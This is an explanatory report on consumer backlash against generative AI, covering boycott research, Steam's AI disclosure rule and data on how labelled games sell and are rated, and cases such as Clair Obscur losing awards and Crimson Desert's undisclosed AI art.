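# Consumer and Audience Backlash as a Force on How AI Is Used and Built

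## How customers put pressure on companies, and how to tell whether it worked

Consumer backlash against artificial intelligence (AI) is public opposition, by customers and audiences, to how companies use or build AI. Much of it concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code. Players have objected to generated art in video games, readers to novels they suspected AI had written, and viewers to generated advertisements. Chatbot users have also protested against developers, as in the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Some critics want AI removed from a product entirely, while others want it labelled or want a developer to run its business differently.

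Companies have given way in some of these disputes and waited out others. It can be hard to tell which happened, and why, because a company under attack may announce a change it had already planned, or drop a practice for a month and then bring it back. A larger question is whether customers can only influence where companies apply AI or can also push them to make AI systems safer. Boycotts are far older than AI, and researchers have measured their effect on sales, share prices and corporate decisions, so this section starts with that research.

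### Exit and voice

The basic terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Customers who dislike what a company does can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit reduces revenue, which is hard for managers to ignore, but it doesn't show why customers left, since they also leave over price or for a better rival product. Voice gives managers the reason, but it takes customers more effort, and managers can disregard it unless they have a reason to act, usually the possibility that the people complaining will leave.

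Hirschman describes loyalty as the attachment that keeps people from leaving at once, which gives complaints time to work. He also saw two ways in which exit can fail. The customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the company loses its best-informed complaints. And when every company in a market has the same fault, unhappy customers only move from one to another, so each firm loses some and gains some from its rivals, and none has a reason to improve. The same can happen with chatbots. If all the large developers follow the same practice, a user who switches subscriptions puts no lasting pressure on any of them.

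A boycott combines exit and voice. It is an organised refusal to buy or use something, meant to change a company's conduct, and the organisers normally state their reason and what would bring them back. In the simplest case, managers concede once they expect to lose more from the boycott than from the concession. This requires that enough of the boycotters were already customers and that they have something else to buy.

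In a buycott, the reverse of a boycott, people deliberately buy from a company to reward its conduct. A reader who seeks out publishers that promise human authors is taking part in one. Buycotts can also help a company under attack, when people start buying from it to show that they approve of whatever caused the offence.

Critics can also demand that companies label AI-generated content, which doesn't require persuading anyone to join a boycott. The label tells buyers which products used AI, so those who object can avoid them. A company that expects buyers to do this may decide not to use AI at all.

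Reputational pressure can work even if customers keep buying. Critics make a damaging claim, and journalists and social media users spread it. Investors, employees, suppliers and perhaps regulators, whose confidence the company needs, begin to worry. Managers then make concessions to end the bad publicity. Evidence from earlier boycotts suggests that this is more common than pressure through lost sales.

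### What earlier boycotts achieved

Brayden King, a management scholar at Northwestern University, studied boycotts reported in major American newspapers between 1990 and 2005 to find out why some companies concede and others do not (*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, 2008). Of the 144 firms in his sample, 53 (37%) conceded, according to a university summary quoted by NewsOne in *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott drew a great deal of press attention, and this attention had a stronger effect on companies whose reputations had recently fallen. An earlier fall in sales had no statistically significant effect, although King had expected it to make companies more likely to concede.

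King's explanation is that managers worry more about the company's reputation than its revenue. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," King said in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017). Shopping is habitual, and even people who publicly denounce a company may keep buying from it. Often the boycotters were never customers, and King gave the example of animal-rights activists who boycott the fried-chicken chain KFC.

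The 2008 result warrants caution. A grave offence could cause both heavy coverage and a quick concession, which would make the coverage seem more influential than it was. The success rate also includes only boycotts that had already reached a national newspaper. The many unreported ones probably did worse, and leaving them out would inflate the rate through a selection effect. The rate also varies between samples of reported boycotts. The Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) gives a figure of about 25% for a later data set.

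That later data set covered 133 boycotts over the same years. Only 9% concerned problems with a product. Religious grievances were the most common at 23%, followed by racial discrimination at 13%, so most of these campaigns, like many over AI, opposed a company's conduct rather than the quality of its products. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, used these boycotts to separate two kinds of harm. Market disruption is damage to a company's ability to earn and raise money, which King measured by its share price. Mediated disruption is damage to its image through the press, measured by the number of newspaper articles after the first reports.

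A share price moves every day for reasons that have nothing to do with boycotts, so King needed an estimate of what it would have done otherwise. The standard method is to calculate an abnormal return:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the return on the company's shares on a given day, and M is the return on the whole market that day. α and β describe how the shares normally move with the market, and King estimated them from the 239 trading days before the boycott. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market falls by 1%, the shares should fall by 1.2%. If the shares instead fall by 2%, their abnormal return is −0.8 percentage points. King added up the abnormal returns for the day of the announcement and the day after, and excluded cases where another important event, such as an earnings report or a lawsuit, had affected the company at the same time.

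Share prices fell by an average of half a percent when a boycott was announced, and then by 0.7% for each day of national coverage, according to the Kellogg School of Management. For a company worth $10 billion, the initial fall would be $50 million. These falls reflect investors' opinion of the damage, which can be wrong, and studies disagree, so any single share-price figure is weak evidence. Pacific Standard's *When Corporate Boycotts Work* cites a 1986 analysis in which companies lost an average of more than $120 million in market value over two months, and a 1997 analysis in which their value rose on the day of the news.

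The findings on press coverage are of more practical use. Formal organisations, public demonstrations and celebrity support all brought a boycott more articles, but none of them affected the initial share-price reaction. Companies high in *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired firms lost less on the stock market at first, but drew 4.4 times the coverage of unranked firms. King advised such companies to concede early, which is somewhat at odds with the 2008 finding that companies with strong reputations felt able to hold out. Perhaps the most vulnerable company is a famous one whose reputation has started to slip, though King did not test this directly.

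Danye Wang, an accounting researcher, studied customers' behavior using data on store visits and card payments at more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020. Wang found that consumer campaigns rarely succeed and that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power over a company, as the University of Iowa reported in *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*. These findings don't conflict with King's, because the two measured different things. Both found that most customers keep shopping, but King argues that companies sometimes concede anyway.

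### Goya and Bud Light

A boycott can attract wide attention without reducing sales. In July 2020 Robert Unanue, the chief executive of the Latin food company Goya, praised President Trump at the White House. Critics called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a buycott. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) tracked household purchases. The boycott dominated social media and the news, yet Goya's sales rose by 22%, and by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties.

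Goya's sales gain disappeared within three weeks. It came largely from first-time buyers in Republican areas who did not stay with the brand. A modest boycott effect in heavily Democratic counties lasted up to eight weeks, according to INFORMS's *How Much Impact Do Boycotts and Buycotts Actually Have on Brand Sales?*. Latino households, Goya's core customers, did not significantly cut their purchases. Anyone judging by the number of posts would have got the direction of the effect wrong. As Tuchman said in Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?*, without the sales data "you'd think it's probably catastrophic for the brand."

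In April 2023 the beer brand Bud Light worked with a transgender influencer on a social media post, and conservative customers began a boycott. Sales fell by 28% over the next three months, with larger losses in Republican counties, according to *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (2024), a Harvard Business Review article by the same three researchers. Unlike Goya's gain, the fall did not fade within weeks, and in Democratic counties it grew over time.

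The Bud Light boycott was unusual in several ways. Joining was easy because beer drinkers had plenty of alternatives on the same shelf, and politicians and celebrities kept the story going. There was also no buycott to offset the lost sales. Some LGBTQ advocates saw the company's first response as an attempt to placate the boycotters, and ABC News reported that this caused frustration on the left as well. Retailers and distributors then gave Bud Light less shelf space, which the researchers think likely caused the further decline in Democratic counties. With less of the beer on display, even people with no opinion about the boycott bought less of it.

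The Bud Light boycott was unusually effective. "Generally, boycotts get called and have very little effect," Gerald Davis, a professor of organisational behaviour at the University of Michigan, told ABC News. The case shows that a boycott can hurt sales for months when switching is easy and the businesses between the company and its customers also start to pull back.

### When buyers cannot see how a thing was made

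Bud Light's customers knew what they were refusing, but customers who object to generative AI often don't. Economists sort a product's qualities by when a buyer can check them. A buyer can see a coat's colour before purchase and learns how a meal tastes by eating it. Other qualities stay hidden even afterwards. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni named these credence qualities, and a product that has one is called a credence good. Their standard example was repair work, where a customer who pays for a new part usually can't tell whether the old one needed replacing. Free-range eggs are also credence goods, because an egg looks and tastes much the same wherever the hen lived.

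Human authorship is increasingly a credence quality, one that buyers can't verify even after using the product. A careful buyer could spot early AI-generated images by their malformed hands and garbled lettering, but such clues are disappearing as the tools improve. A reader can finish and enjoy a novel without knowing whether a person wrote it.

This weakens exit, because customers cannot refuse to buy AI-generated work if they don't know which work it is. It also hurts sellers who don't use AI. If an illustrator's picture costs more than a generated one and buyers cannot tell them apart, neither the buyers nor the illustrator's publisher has much reason to pay the difference. Labels are meant to fix this, but each of the three main kinds has its own weakness.

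An AI disclosure is a statement to buyers that a product contains or was made with generative AI, such as the one Steam, an online shop for computer games, asks developers to provide. Where buyers dislike AI, a seller who discloses it loses sales that staying silent would have kept, so someone has to enforce the rule. A "no AI" claim is a seller's own statement that no generative AI was used, and sellers have a financial incentive to make it falsely. A human-made certificate is a mark that a third party licenses to show that people made a work. The certifier has a reputation to protect, which helps, but it still has to check the work, for instance by asking for drafts and working files, and that costs money. All three also require someone to decide which uses of AI count. A one-word label doesn't distinguish a game whose programmers used an AI coding assistant from one with wholly generated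 art, though most players see the two as very different.

### Pressure on use and pressure on safety

Suppose that players find AI-generated portraits in a game and demand that the studio replace them with an artist's work. This is pressure on use, because it concerns where a company applies AI. The studio can comply by paying an artist for new portraits and releasing an update. The company that trained the image generator loses at most one customer and doesn't change the generator.

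Now suppose that subscribers to a chatbot threaten to cancel unless its developer lets outside experts test each new model for dangerous abilities before release. This is pressure on safety, meaning pressure over how an AI system is trained, tested, restricted or released so that it does less harm. The decision belongs to a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general AI models, and agreeing may mean delaying a release or giving up a feature while competitors go ahead. Subscribers cannot inspect the tests as they can the new portraits, so safety is itself a credence quality, and they depend on outside testers, regulators or the developer's word.

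Success with one kind of demand is therefore little evidence of success with the other. A hundred studios could drop generated art without any model becoming safer, and a developer could greatly improve its safety testing while its models still produced the advertisements that viewers hate. Some demands involve both use and safety. A customer who wants a developer to refuse military work is objecting to a use, but a contract may also limit what the model is allowed to do, and those limits are a matter of safety.

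### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to a boycotted beer and a boycotted chatbot:

- What did the critics demand?
- What did the backlash cost the company?
- What did the company change?
- Did the change last?

A concession is a change that a company makes in the direction its critics demanded, so the demand has to be identified first. In May 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem set in a tooth, and demanded that the company withdraw it. Toyota withdrew it and also announced a 35% increase in its spending with minority-owned businesses. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television programmes the group considered indecent. After two months the company paid for newspaper advertisements that defended its support for "traditional American values on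 television". King (2011) treats this response as impression management, and it is not a concession in the sense used here. Apologies and statements of principle are not concessions either until the company changes some practice.

Backlash can harm a company through lost sales, a lower share price, bad press or the expense of redoing the work. These should be considered separately because each can occur without the others. A company can also suffer serious harm without conceding, or concede after little harm, as King's companies showed. Angry posts are weak evidence of any of these outcomes, as Goya's sales show.

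Whether a change appears to have lasted depends on when it is measured. Goya's gain disappeared within three weeks, but measuring Bud Light's losses after three weeks would have missed the later ones in Democratic counties. A company that withdraws one AI-generated advertisement and runs another the following Christmas has conceded very little. Writing a new rule into its contracts with artists would bind it to some degree.

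With all four, it is hard to know what the company would have done anyway. King could compare a share price with the rest of the market, but there is no such index for decisions. A studio that removes generated art after an outcry may have only meant it as a placeholder, and a developer that adds a safeguard may have been testing it for months. The best available evidence is indirect: whether the company defended the practice until the outcry began, whether similar companies that escaped criticism made the same change, and whether internal documents or former staff give the reason. A reversal within days of a public defence is fairly convincing evidence that the outcry worked, but a change that the whole industry made in the same year is not convincing.

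Journalists write about the boycotts that spread, which makes backlash look stronger than it is. But lists of cases also leave out some of its successes, such as when a publisher quietly decides against an AI-generated cover because of what happened to a competitor.

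## Steam's AI disclosure rule and what it did to the games market

Since January 2024, Valve has required developers to disclose AI use in games sold on Steam, its online shop. Buyers can see the disclosure before they pay, and 18,890 released games now carry one, according to the running count in GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*. Steam also shows how many people have reviewed each game and how many of them recommend it, so analysts can check whether players avoid the labelled games. These games seem to get fewer buyers and lower ratings, but it is much harder to say how much of this comes from AI, because the developers who use it differ from those who don't.

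### What developers must declare

Before its 2024 disclosure rule, Valve rejected some games with AI-generated content. TechPowerUp reported one developer's complaint that Valve had twice refused a game with "fairly obviously AI-generated" material because the developer did not own the necessary rights. The rule allowed more use of generative AI but required developers to disclose it to players, according to Engadget's *Around a fifth of Steam Next Fest demos*. The disclosure requirement therefore seems to have come more from Valve's concerns about copyright than from any campaign by players.

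Developers declare their use of AI in the content survey, a form they fill in when they submit a game, and Valve added the questions about AI in January 2024, Tom's Hardware reported. The form separates pre-generated content, which a developer makes with AI before release, from live-generated content, which the game produces as someone plays, such as a character's replies in an open conversation. The original wording covered any content "created with the help of AI tools during development" and gave art, code and sound as examples, according to a comment on Hacker News. Developers must also describe how they used AI, and Steam shows the description on the game's store page under the heading "AI Generated Content Disclosure", as Video Games Chronicle's *Steam games disclosing generative AI use ‘are up 800%’ this year* (2025) explained.

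In January 2026 Valve rewrote the form so that developers have to disclose AI use only for content that players consume. They no longer have to mention tools they use for "efficiency gains". A developer must still disclose an AI-generated forest background that ships with the game, but doesn't have to disclose that a programmer used an AI assistant to find bugs, which the 2024 wording appeared to require.

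PCGamesN called the new form a clarification rather than a complete overhaul. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) presents it as a response to backlash from developers, who complained that the label alone drew negative reviews, however little AI they had used. The timing fits, but Valve may have had other reasons. If the paper is right, the main concession over the label so far went to developers and left buyers with less information.

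### The argument over the label

The label's best-known critic is Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, which runs a rival store. He argued in 2025 that AI disclosures "make no sense" because generative tools will be involved in "nearly all future production". He thinks a store might as well tell buyers which game engine or programming language a developer used.

Part of this objection has grown stronger with time. About half of new games now carry the label, and it would no longer help anyone choose if nearly every game carried it. The label also doesn't distinguish small uses of AI from large ones, but this is a reason to make it more detailed. Bazzaz and Cooper propose that developers state which parts they generated with AI, how people checked them and why they used AI.

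The comparison with game engines is less convincing. Few players have moral objections to an engine, while many object to generated art even when it looks good. Players also have trouble recognizing generated work. In an earlier experiment, Bazzaz and Cooper had people play short levels of *Super Mario Bros.* and *Sokoban* and guess who or what had made each one. The players' guesses were barely better than chance. Without a disclosure, buyers who want to avoid generated work have to rely on guesses like these.

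Many people who work in the industry want the label to cover more. In a survey reported in *Game Developers Want Stronger AI Disclosure Rules on Steam, Survey Shows* (2026), 88.4% of respondents thought Steam should require disclosure of all generative AI use, and almost half disagreed with the January rewrite. Game workers have a personal interest in the rule, since a label that puts buyers off generated art protects artists' jobs. More of them also now object to the technology itself. In the 2026 Game Developers Conference survey of more than 2,300 professionals, 52% said generative AI was harming the industry, up from 18% two years earlier (Madanamootoo and Alla, *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, 2026).

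Players have asked for a filter that hides games with the label. By early November 2026 Steam still did not offer one, although a programmer had released a browser extension that makes the disclosures easier to notice. Valve responded that it did not want to be a gatekeeper for developers' choice of tools, according to PC Gamer's *Valve admits Steam has an AI slop and cloning problem*. A filter would not ban any tool, so this doesn't really explain why players can't have one. Valve did change its release rules that month, but to clear a backlog of approvals after a flood of new games, many of them made with AI (Dent, 2026, *Valve just changed its Steam release rules*).

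### From 1.7% to half of new releases

In October 2026, 49.9% of new games on Steam disclosed AI-generated content, compared with 1.7% in January 2024. A Reddit user calculated these shares by counting the disclosure flags in Steam's data for about 63,600 games released since January 2024, and posted the results on r/Steam. 松本 (2026) reported the analysis for a Japanese games site in *Steam新作の生成AI使用、26年10月は「約半数」が開示*. Two other databases give similar shares for each year.

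| Share of new games with an AI disclosure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit analysis, reported by 松本 | 13.2% | 24.0% | 40.1% |
| SteamDB, calculated from counts in GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* | 12.0% | 22.1% | 41.7% |
| GaugeDB | 11.2% | 20.1% | 41.0% |

The starting figure of 1.7% makes the growth look steeper than it was. *Three years of AI on Steam*, fragwyz's census of 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026, found that the share of releases disclosing AI use jumped from about 1% in January 2024 to about 7% in February, when the first games submitted under the new rule appeared. Most of the January games with a label probably got it later. Starting from 7%, the share has grown about sevenfold, which is still very fast. Fragwyz expected AI-disclosed games to reach half of all releases in 2027 or 2028, but they reached it in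 October 2026.

The 2026 rewrite can't explain the increase, because a narrower rule should have reduced disclosures. Labelled games have also added to total releases. Over the census period, launches without a disclosure rose from about 1,030 to 1,320 a month, while launches with one rose from almost none to about 530.

Art was the most common use of AI in the Reddit analysis, at 63% of games that disclosed AI use, followed by text or translation (30%), the store page or marketing (26%), music (21%), code (16%) and voices (7%). Only 3% generated content during play, and 8% used AI only for the store page. A buyer who avoided every labelled game would therefore miss some with no AI-generated content in the game itself.

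### Half the reviews

The market data firm Game Oracle produced the largest estimate of what AI costs a developer. Its analyst estimated how many reviews a game gets if its developer uses AI, compared with how many it would have got otherwise. Burton (2025), in *AI in Games*, explains that only developers know their sales, so analysts across the industry use reviews as a substitute. This works if a fairly steady share of buyers write reviews. The census author, for example, assumes 30 copies sold for each review.

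Game Oracle counted the first-month reviews of 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025. Of these, 17.9% disclosed using AI. It left out free games because their review counts don't indicate sales. Without adjustments, games that disclosed AI had slightly fewer reviews, and more of them had none. Game Oracle then compared games with similar publishers, developer experience and game type, and found that developers who used AI got about 53% fewer reviews, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*.

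Suppose a game would have had 100 reviews in its first month without AI. By the estimate, it would get 47 with AI. At 30 copies per review, sales fall from 3,000 to 1,410, and at a price of $10, revenue falls from $30,000 to $14,100 before discounts and Steam's share. The figure of 30 is only a rough average, but the 53% drop doesn't depend on it as long as the ratio of copies to reviews is the same for games with and without AI. The ratio may differ because buyers who are angry about AI may be more likely to write a review, which would hide some of the lost sales, or because buyers who find a cheaply made game dull may not bother to review it, which would exaggerate the loss.

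A hidden factor could also produce the gap. If developers with small budgets use AI more often and sell fewer games for other reasons, AI will look harmful even if it has no effect. Game Oracle said such a factor would have to both multiply the odds of using AI by 2.7 and reduce reviews by 22% to explain away the penalty.

These two numbers cannot account for a 53% gap. Even if every game with AI had the hidden factor and no other game did, a factor that reduces reviews by 22% would give the games with AI only 22% fewer reviews, leaving the other 31 points unexplained. The figures may describe a weaker test, such as how strong a factor would have to be before the result stopped being statistically significant.

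A hidden factor would have to be much stronger to produce the whole gap. Suppose that 80% of the games with AI and 20% of the others had very small budgets, and that a very small budget cut a game's reviews from 100 to 25. The games with AI would then average 40 reviews and the others 85, a difference of 53% even if AI had no effect. The estimate is harder to dismiss than Game Oracle's own figures suggest. But a factor this strong is possible on Steam, where the census estimates that 1% of games take about 94% of revenue. A bigger budget or a better marketing campaign can easily multiply a game's reviews by four, and a developer's experience and publisher are only partial indicators of either.

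Even if AI did cause the whole drop, Game Oracle's evidence doesn't show that stigma was the reason, as its term "AI stigma" implies. The comparison covers everything that changes when a developer uses AI. Some players may leave because they see the disclosure, which is a reaction to AI itself, while others may never read it and simply dislike the pictures.

Game Oracle found no difference for low-quality games but a larger one for successful developers. Tech4Gamers' *AI Use In Games Leads To 40-60% Drop In Sales, Study Reveals* reported this as a 40–60% fall in sales for established studios, although the data were reviews. The pattern makes sense because a game that would have had only two reviews anyway can't lose many.

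### Lower ratings

Review counts suggest how many people bought a game, while ratings show whether they liked it. Bazzaz and Cooper collected 508,192 English-language Steam reviews and found that 68.4% of reviews for games with an AI disclosure recommended the game, compared with 86.3% in their comparison group.

The comparison group consists of games with procedural generation, an older technique in which rules written by a programmer assemble levels or worlds, often differently each time someone plays. Bazzaz and Cooper chose this technique because players came to accept it after years of suspicion, and their stated aim is to compare how players see two technologies. That comparison is reasonable, but these games are a poor stand-in for ordinary games without AI. A game carries the procedural generation tag only if enough players have noticed the technique and voted for the tag, which favours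 games that people play and care about. They also cost more, at an average of $14.70 for paid titles against $10.23.

The gap shrinks when the two groups are more alike. Among paid games, 78.9% of reviews recommended those with AI and 86.9% recommended the procedural ones, a difference of 8 points. Among free games, the difference was 33 points. The difference was 27.5 points for action games and 1.6 for simulations. Games in early access, which developers sell unfinished, had a gap of 8 points, perhaps because some players took the generated art for a placeholder.

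Bazzaz and Cooper also adjusted for price, early access and playing time together, and found that AI multiplied the odds of a recommendation by 0.63. At that ratio, a recommendation rate of 86% would fall to about 79%, with a much larger fall for free games. The adjustment for playing time is debatable, since players may stop early because they dislike a game's art.

Simpler comparisons give similar results. In the Reddit analysis, games with at least 50 reviews averaged 77% positive with a disclosure and 83% without. Game Oracle found that median ratings differed by about 4% among games with at least 100 reviews. A gap of four to eight points among games that found an audience is probably a better guide than the 17.9-point figure.

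Two smaller studies add little to this. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) searched 6,601 negative reviews for words such as "AI", "stolen", "soulless" and "lazy". The rate was 22.26% for games with a disclosure and 17.20% for games without. The interval for the 5.07-point difference runs from −2.97 to 12.90, so the data are compatible with no difference. The interval is wide partly because only 19 of the 89 games had no disclosure. The study measured what unhappy players wrote, not how many players were unhappy, so even a clear result would not have shown a penalty in ratings or sales.

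Madanamootoo and Alla took a sample of games from the same data and found that 86 titles with a disclosure had a median of 85.9% positive reviews, which Steam classes as "Very Positive". Their 54 games without one had a median of 97.8%. Every one of the 54 was above 80%, so this was clearly an unusually well-liked group, and Madanamootoo and Alla themselves decline to treat the gap as an effect of AI. Both groups also leave out games that hardly anyone reviewed. The sample shows that players don't reject every game with the label, but it can't show that there is no penalty. (Madanamootoo also co-founded a company that offers AI planning tools to game developers.)

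### Thumbs down as protest

Steam reviewers must either recommend a game or not, and the store shows later buyers the percentage who recommended it. Bazzaz and Cooper read 600 reviews that mentioned AI and found several from players who enjoyed a game but used their vote to object to its use of AI. One player loved a game and called it close to perfect, but could not "morally recommend" it because some of the scenery was AI artwork. Another found a free game reasonably fun but voted against it to stop generated art from becoming normal. A third wrote, "If you can't pay artists you don't deserve my support."

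These reviews are what Hirschman called voice. Most of the reviewers had already paid, so they could threaten a developer's sales only by influencing other buyers. Some said they would change their vote if the developer removed the AI content, which gives a small studio a clear demand that it can meet with an update.

Bazzaz and Cooper deliberately chose more negative reviews than positive ones, so their sample can't show how common such protests are. Their larger data set gives an upper limit, since only 7,834 reviews of the games with a disclosure, or 4.7%, mentioned AI, and 49.5% of those still recommended the game. Without these reviews, the recommendation rate would rise from 68.4% to about 69.3%, so open protest explains about one point of the 17.9-point gap. Bazzaz and Cooper believe that many other players share the attitude without saying so. They may be right, but reviews that don't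 mention AI can't show whether a player disapproved of it or was just disappointed by a weak game.

Players mostly objected to how developers used AI. They complained of extra fingers, robotic voices and translations nobody had proofread, and took these as signs that the developer didn't care. Others worried about artists' jobs. Players were more welcoming when AI did something a human author could not, such as hold an unscripted conversation with the player, and a few criticised developers for not using AI to fix bad translations. The broadest complaint was that AI companies trained their image generators on stolen work. A vote against a game does not directly affect that, because the game's developer did not train the generator.

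### Which developers use AI

Selection effects could explain much of the difference in both sales and ratings. In the Reddit analysis, 47% of 2026 games with fewer than ten reviews disclosed AI, compared with 14% of those with at least 1,000. The label may drive players away. It may also be that beginners and people working alone, whose games rarely sell, are the most likely to use AI because they can't draw or pay someone who can. Disclosure also rose during 2026, so later games were more likely to have a label and had less time to collect reviews.

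The census of 53,597 games deals with that last problem by comparing games launched in the same month. A game with a disclosure was only about 55% as likely as one without to reach 100 reviews, and that ratio had not improved in two years. Games with AI made up about 33% of launches by mid-2026, but only about 10–27% of sales in late 2025 and 2026, again judged by reviews. Their share of sales had grown because there were more of them, and it varied widely from quarter to quarter because one or two hits made up much of the total.

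These figures are similar to Game Oracle's, but the census did not adjust for budget, publisher or experience, so the agreement doesn't confirm that AI was the cause. The census does offer some evidence of selection. It compared the disclosures of 138 successful games with those of 400 flops. The flops were more likely to mention generated images (72% against 57%), while the successes were three times as likely to mention voices or translation. The flops' statements were also shorter, with a median of 13 words against 22. Many of the flops seem to have been quick projects with little beyond generated pictures, and would probably have sold badly with any art.

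The sales penalty for a well-made game is probably real, since Game Oracle still found a large gap after its adjustments and many players say that generated art puts them off. But the penalty may be much smaller than 53%, because selection could account for a large part of that figure and poor art for some of the rest.

### Why developers keep using it

Most developers have few customers to lose, which helps explain why they would use a tool that drives customers away. In the census, 28% of games had no reviews, and the median game with any reviews had earned about $300. If AI cost the developer of that median game 53% of revenue, the loss would be about $160, far less than an artist would charge for a game's worth of drawings.

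The revenue a developer loses by using AI grows with the game's expected sales. In the earlier example of a $10 game that would have had 100 reviews, the developer receives $21,000 after Steam's 30% cut without AI and $9,870 with it. The loss is about $11,000, so AI still pays if it saves more than that in wages. A studio that expects 10,000 reviews would lose $1.1 million on the same assumptions, and would need a much better reason to use generated art. This fits the low rate of disclosure among games with many reviews. Some beginners would not have made a game at all without AI, so any sale is a gain for them.

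Large studios do use AI, however. *Crimson Desert* and *Arc Raiders* both carry the disclosure, and GamesRadar+ reported that 12 games with one had each earned at least $10 million by late 2025. These studios may use AI in places that players mind less, or sell games that people want enough to overlook it. Strong games appear able to escape the average penalty. Even a heavy average penalty would do little to slow overall adoption, because most of the growth comes from developers who lose almost nothing.

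### Missing and late labels

A developer can also avoid the penalty by not disclosing AI use. Developers make the disclosures themselves, and Valve enforces the rule loosely, often letting undisclosed AI pass even when players can see it, according to 80 Level. Burton assumed that developers would tell the truth because breaking the rules of the store that provides most of their income would be riskier than disclosing. If enforcement is as weak as 80 Level says, that assumption is doubtful, and some of the games that Game Oracle counted as free of AI did use it. This would tend to make the effect of using AI look smaller than it is.

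Players do some of the checking themselves. In one of the reviews that Bazzaz and Cooper read, a player used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to show that a developer had not always disclosed its use of AI, although it claimed it had. Another developer admitted to AI "references and sources of inspiration", and a reviewer replied by pointing to hands with three fingers. Developers may lose more trust by getting caught than by disclosing. Bazzaz and Cooper cite thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, who found that people trust someone less after learning that they used AI for a task, and less still if they learn it from somebody else. A developer that discloses its use of AI is therefore certain to lose some trust, while one that stays silent will lose more only if someone notices, which will happen less often as generated images improve.

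Other developers add the label late. According to the census, 22% of the games with AI that had earned significant revenue added their disclosure after release, in one case 20 months later. Many of these additions came around the January 2026 rewrite, which suggests that the new form led developers to recheck their older games, even though it required less. Late labels also make the results of studies of ratings and sales less clear, because these studies generally sort games by their current label, and many reviews of late-labeled games came from people who bought them before the disclosure appeared.

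The same games could provide a much better test. If a game's sales and ratings fell soon after the label appeared, while the game stayed the same, neither poor art nor a small budget would explain the drop. Wiesinger and colleagues suggest studying how players' reactions develop after a disclosure appears on a store page.

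## Games whose makers were attacked for using AI

Outcomes varied widely between individual games, which averages for thousands of games don't show. Some makers replaced a few pictures and went on selling. Others changed their plans, and one publisher cancelled a game within two days of announcing it. Developers can replace generated material that critics object to in a finished game, but an update can't change the fact that AI was used in making it, which is what other critics objected to.

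### Clair Obscur and its lost awards

*Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a role-playing game from the studio Sandfall Interactive, came out in April 2025. On 26 April a player posted pictures of the game's surface textures and suggested that AI had made them. Engadget's *The Indie Game Awards snatches back two trophies from Clair Obscur* reproduced the post. According to The A.V. Club, screenshots showed a pillar covered in posters with generated text and images, which Sandfall quietly removed soon after release. Sandfall told the newspaper *El País* that some of its staff had briefly tried AI tools in 2022 to make placeholder art, GosuGamers reported.

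The textures had no obvious consequences for Sandfall until 20 December, when the Indie Game Awards took back the Game of the Year and best debut awards it had given *Clair Obscur* two days earlier. Its rules make games developed with generative AI "strictly ineligible", and a Sandfall representative had agreed when entering the game that the studio had used none, according to Comics Beat. The awards went to the runners-up, *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed*, according to VGC. Sandfall had removed the textures months earlier, but the game was still ineligible because the rule covers how a studio develops a game.

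The game's director, Guillaume Broche, said in a question-and-answer session that month that "everything in the game is human-made". He said the team had tried AI and disliked it ("It felt wrong"), and promised that in future "everything will be made by humans", according to Push Square (2025). The first statement fits the updated game but not the version Sandfall originally sold.

Losing the two awards did *Clair Obscur* little damage. Crecente (2026) reports in *Clair Obscur closes in on Game of the Year historic record* that the game had won 334 Game of the Year awards by mid-January 2026, a total only *Elden Ring* has beaten, and that it won five D.I.C.E. Awards in February, including one for art direction. The game has sold millions of copies, and the disqualification came eight months after release, too late to affect early sales.

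### What other awards allow

Other awards bodies disagree about whether to accept games made partly with AI. From 2023, the ENNIE Awards for tabletop role-playing games let creators enter such work. After a backlash, the organisers banned it from the 2025–2026 cycle onwards, including work that AI had only helped to edit, Geek Native reported. BAFTA (2026), the British film, television and games academy, decided after consulting the industry that its 2027 games awards will honour human achievement "regardless of the tools used", though it can ask entrants for evidence of their creative work. *Clair Obscur* had won its Best Game award four months before the announcement.

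In November 2026, 19 judges of the Independent Games Festival announced that they would not vote for any game whose developers had used generative AI, even if only for code. Plunkett (2026) reports in *Some IGF Judges Are 'Declining To Vote For Any Game That Uses* that the festival has no such ban but lets judges vote by their own values. The signatories wrote that some colleagues had been afraid to join them in case it hurt their careers.

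Windows Central objected that strict rules could exclude a growing number of games as AI tools become standard. Enforcement is also difficult because organisers mostly depend on what studios tell them. A studio that admits its AI use to a newspaper loses an award it might have kept by lying.

### Crimson Desert sells millions

The South Korean company Pearl Abyss released *Crimson Desert*, an open-world action game, on 20 March 2026 and sold 2 million copies within 24 hours. Over the first weekend, players shared screenshots of in-game paintings and signs showing people with distorted anatomy. Pearl Abyss confirmed that it had made some images with "experimental AI generative tools" and forgotten to replace them, according to Engadget's *Crimson Desert developer apologizes and promises to replace AI-generated art*. It apologised, admitted that it "should have clearly disclosed" the images,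 and promised a "comprehensive audit" of the game. Pearl Abyss reportedly added the AI disclosure to its Steam page only after launch (Outlook Respawn, 2026), although Valve's disclosure rule covers generated art that ships with a game.

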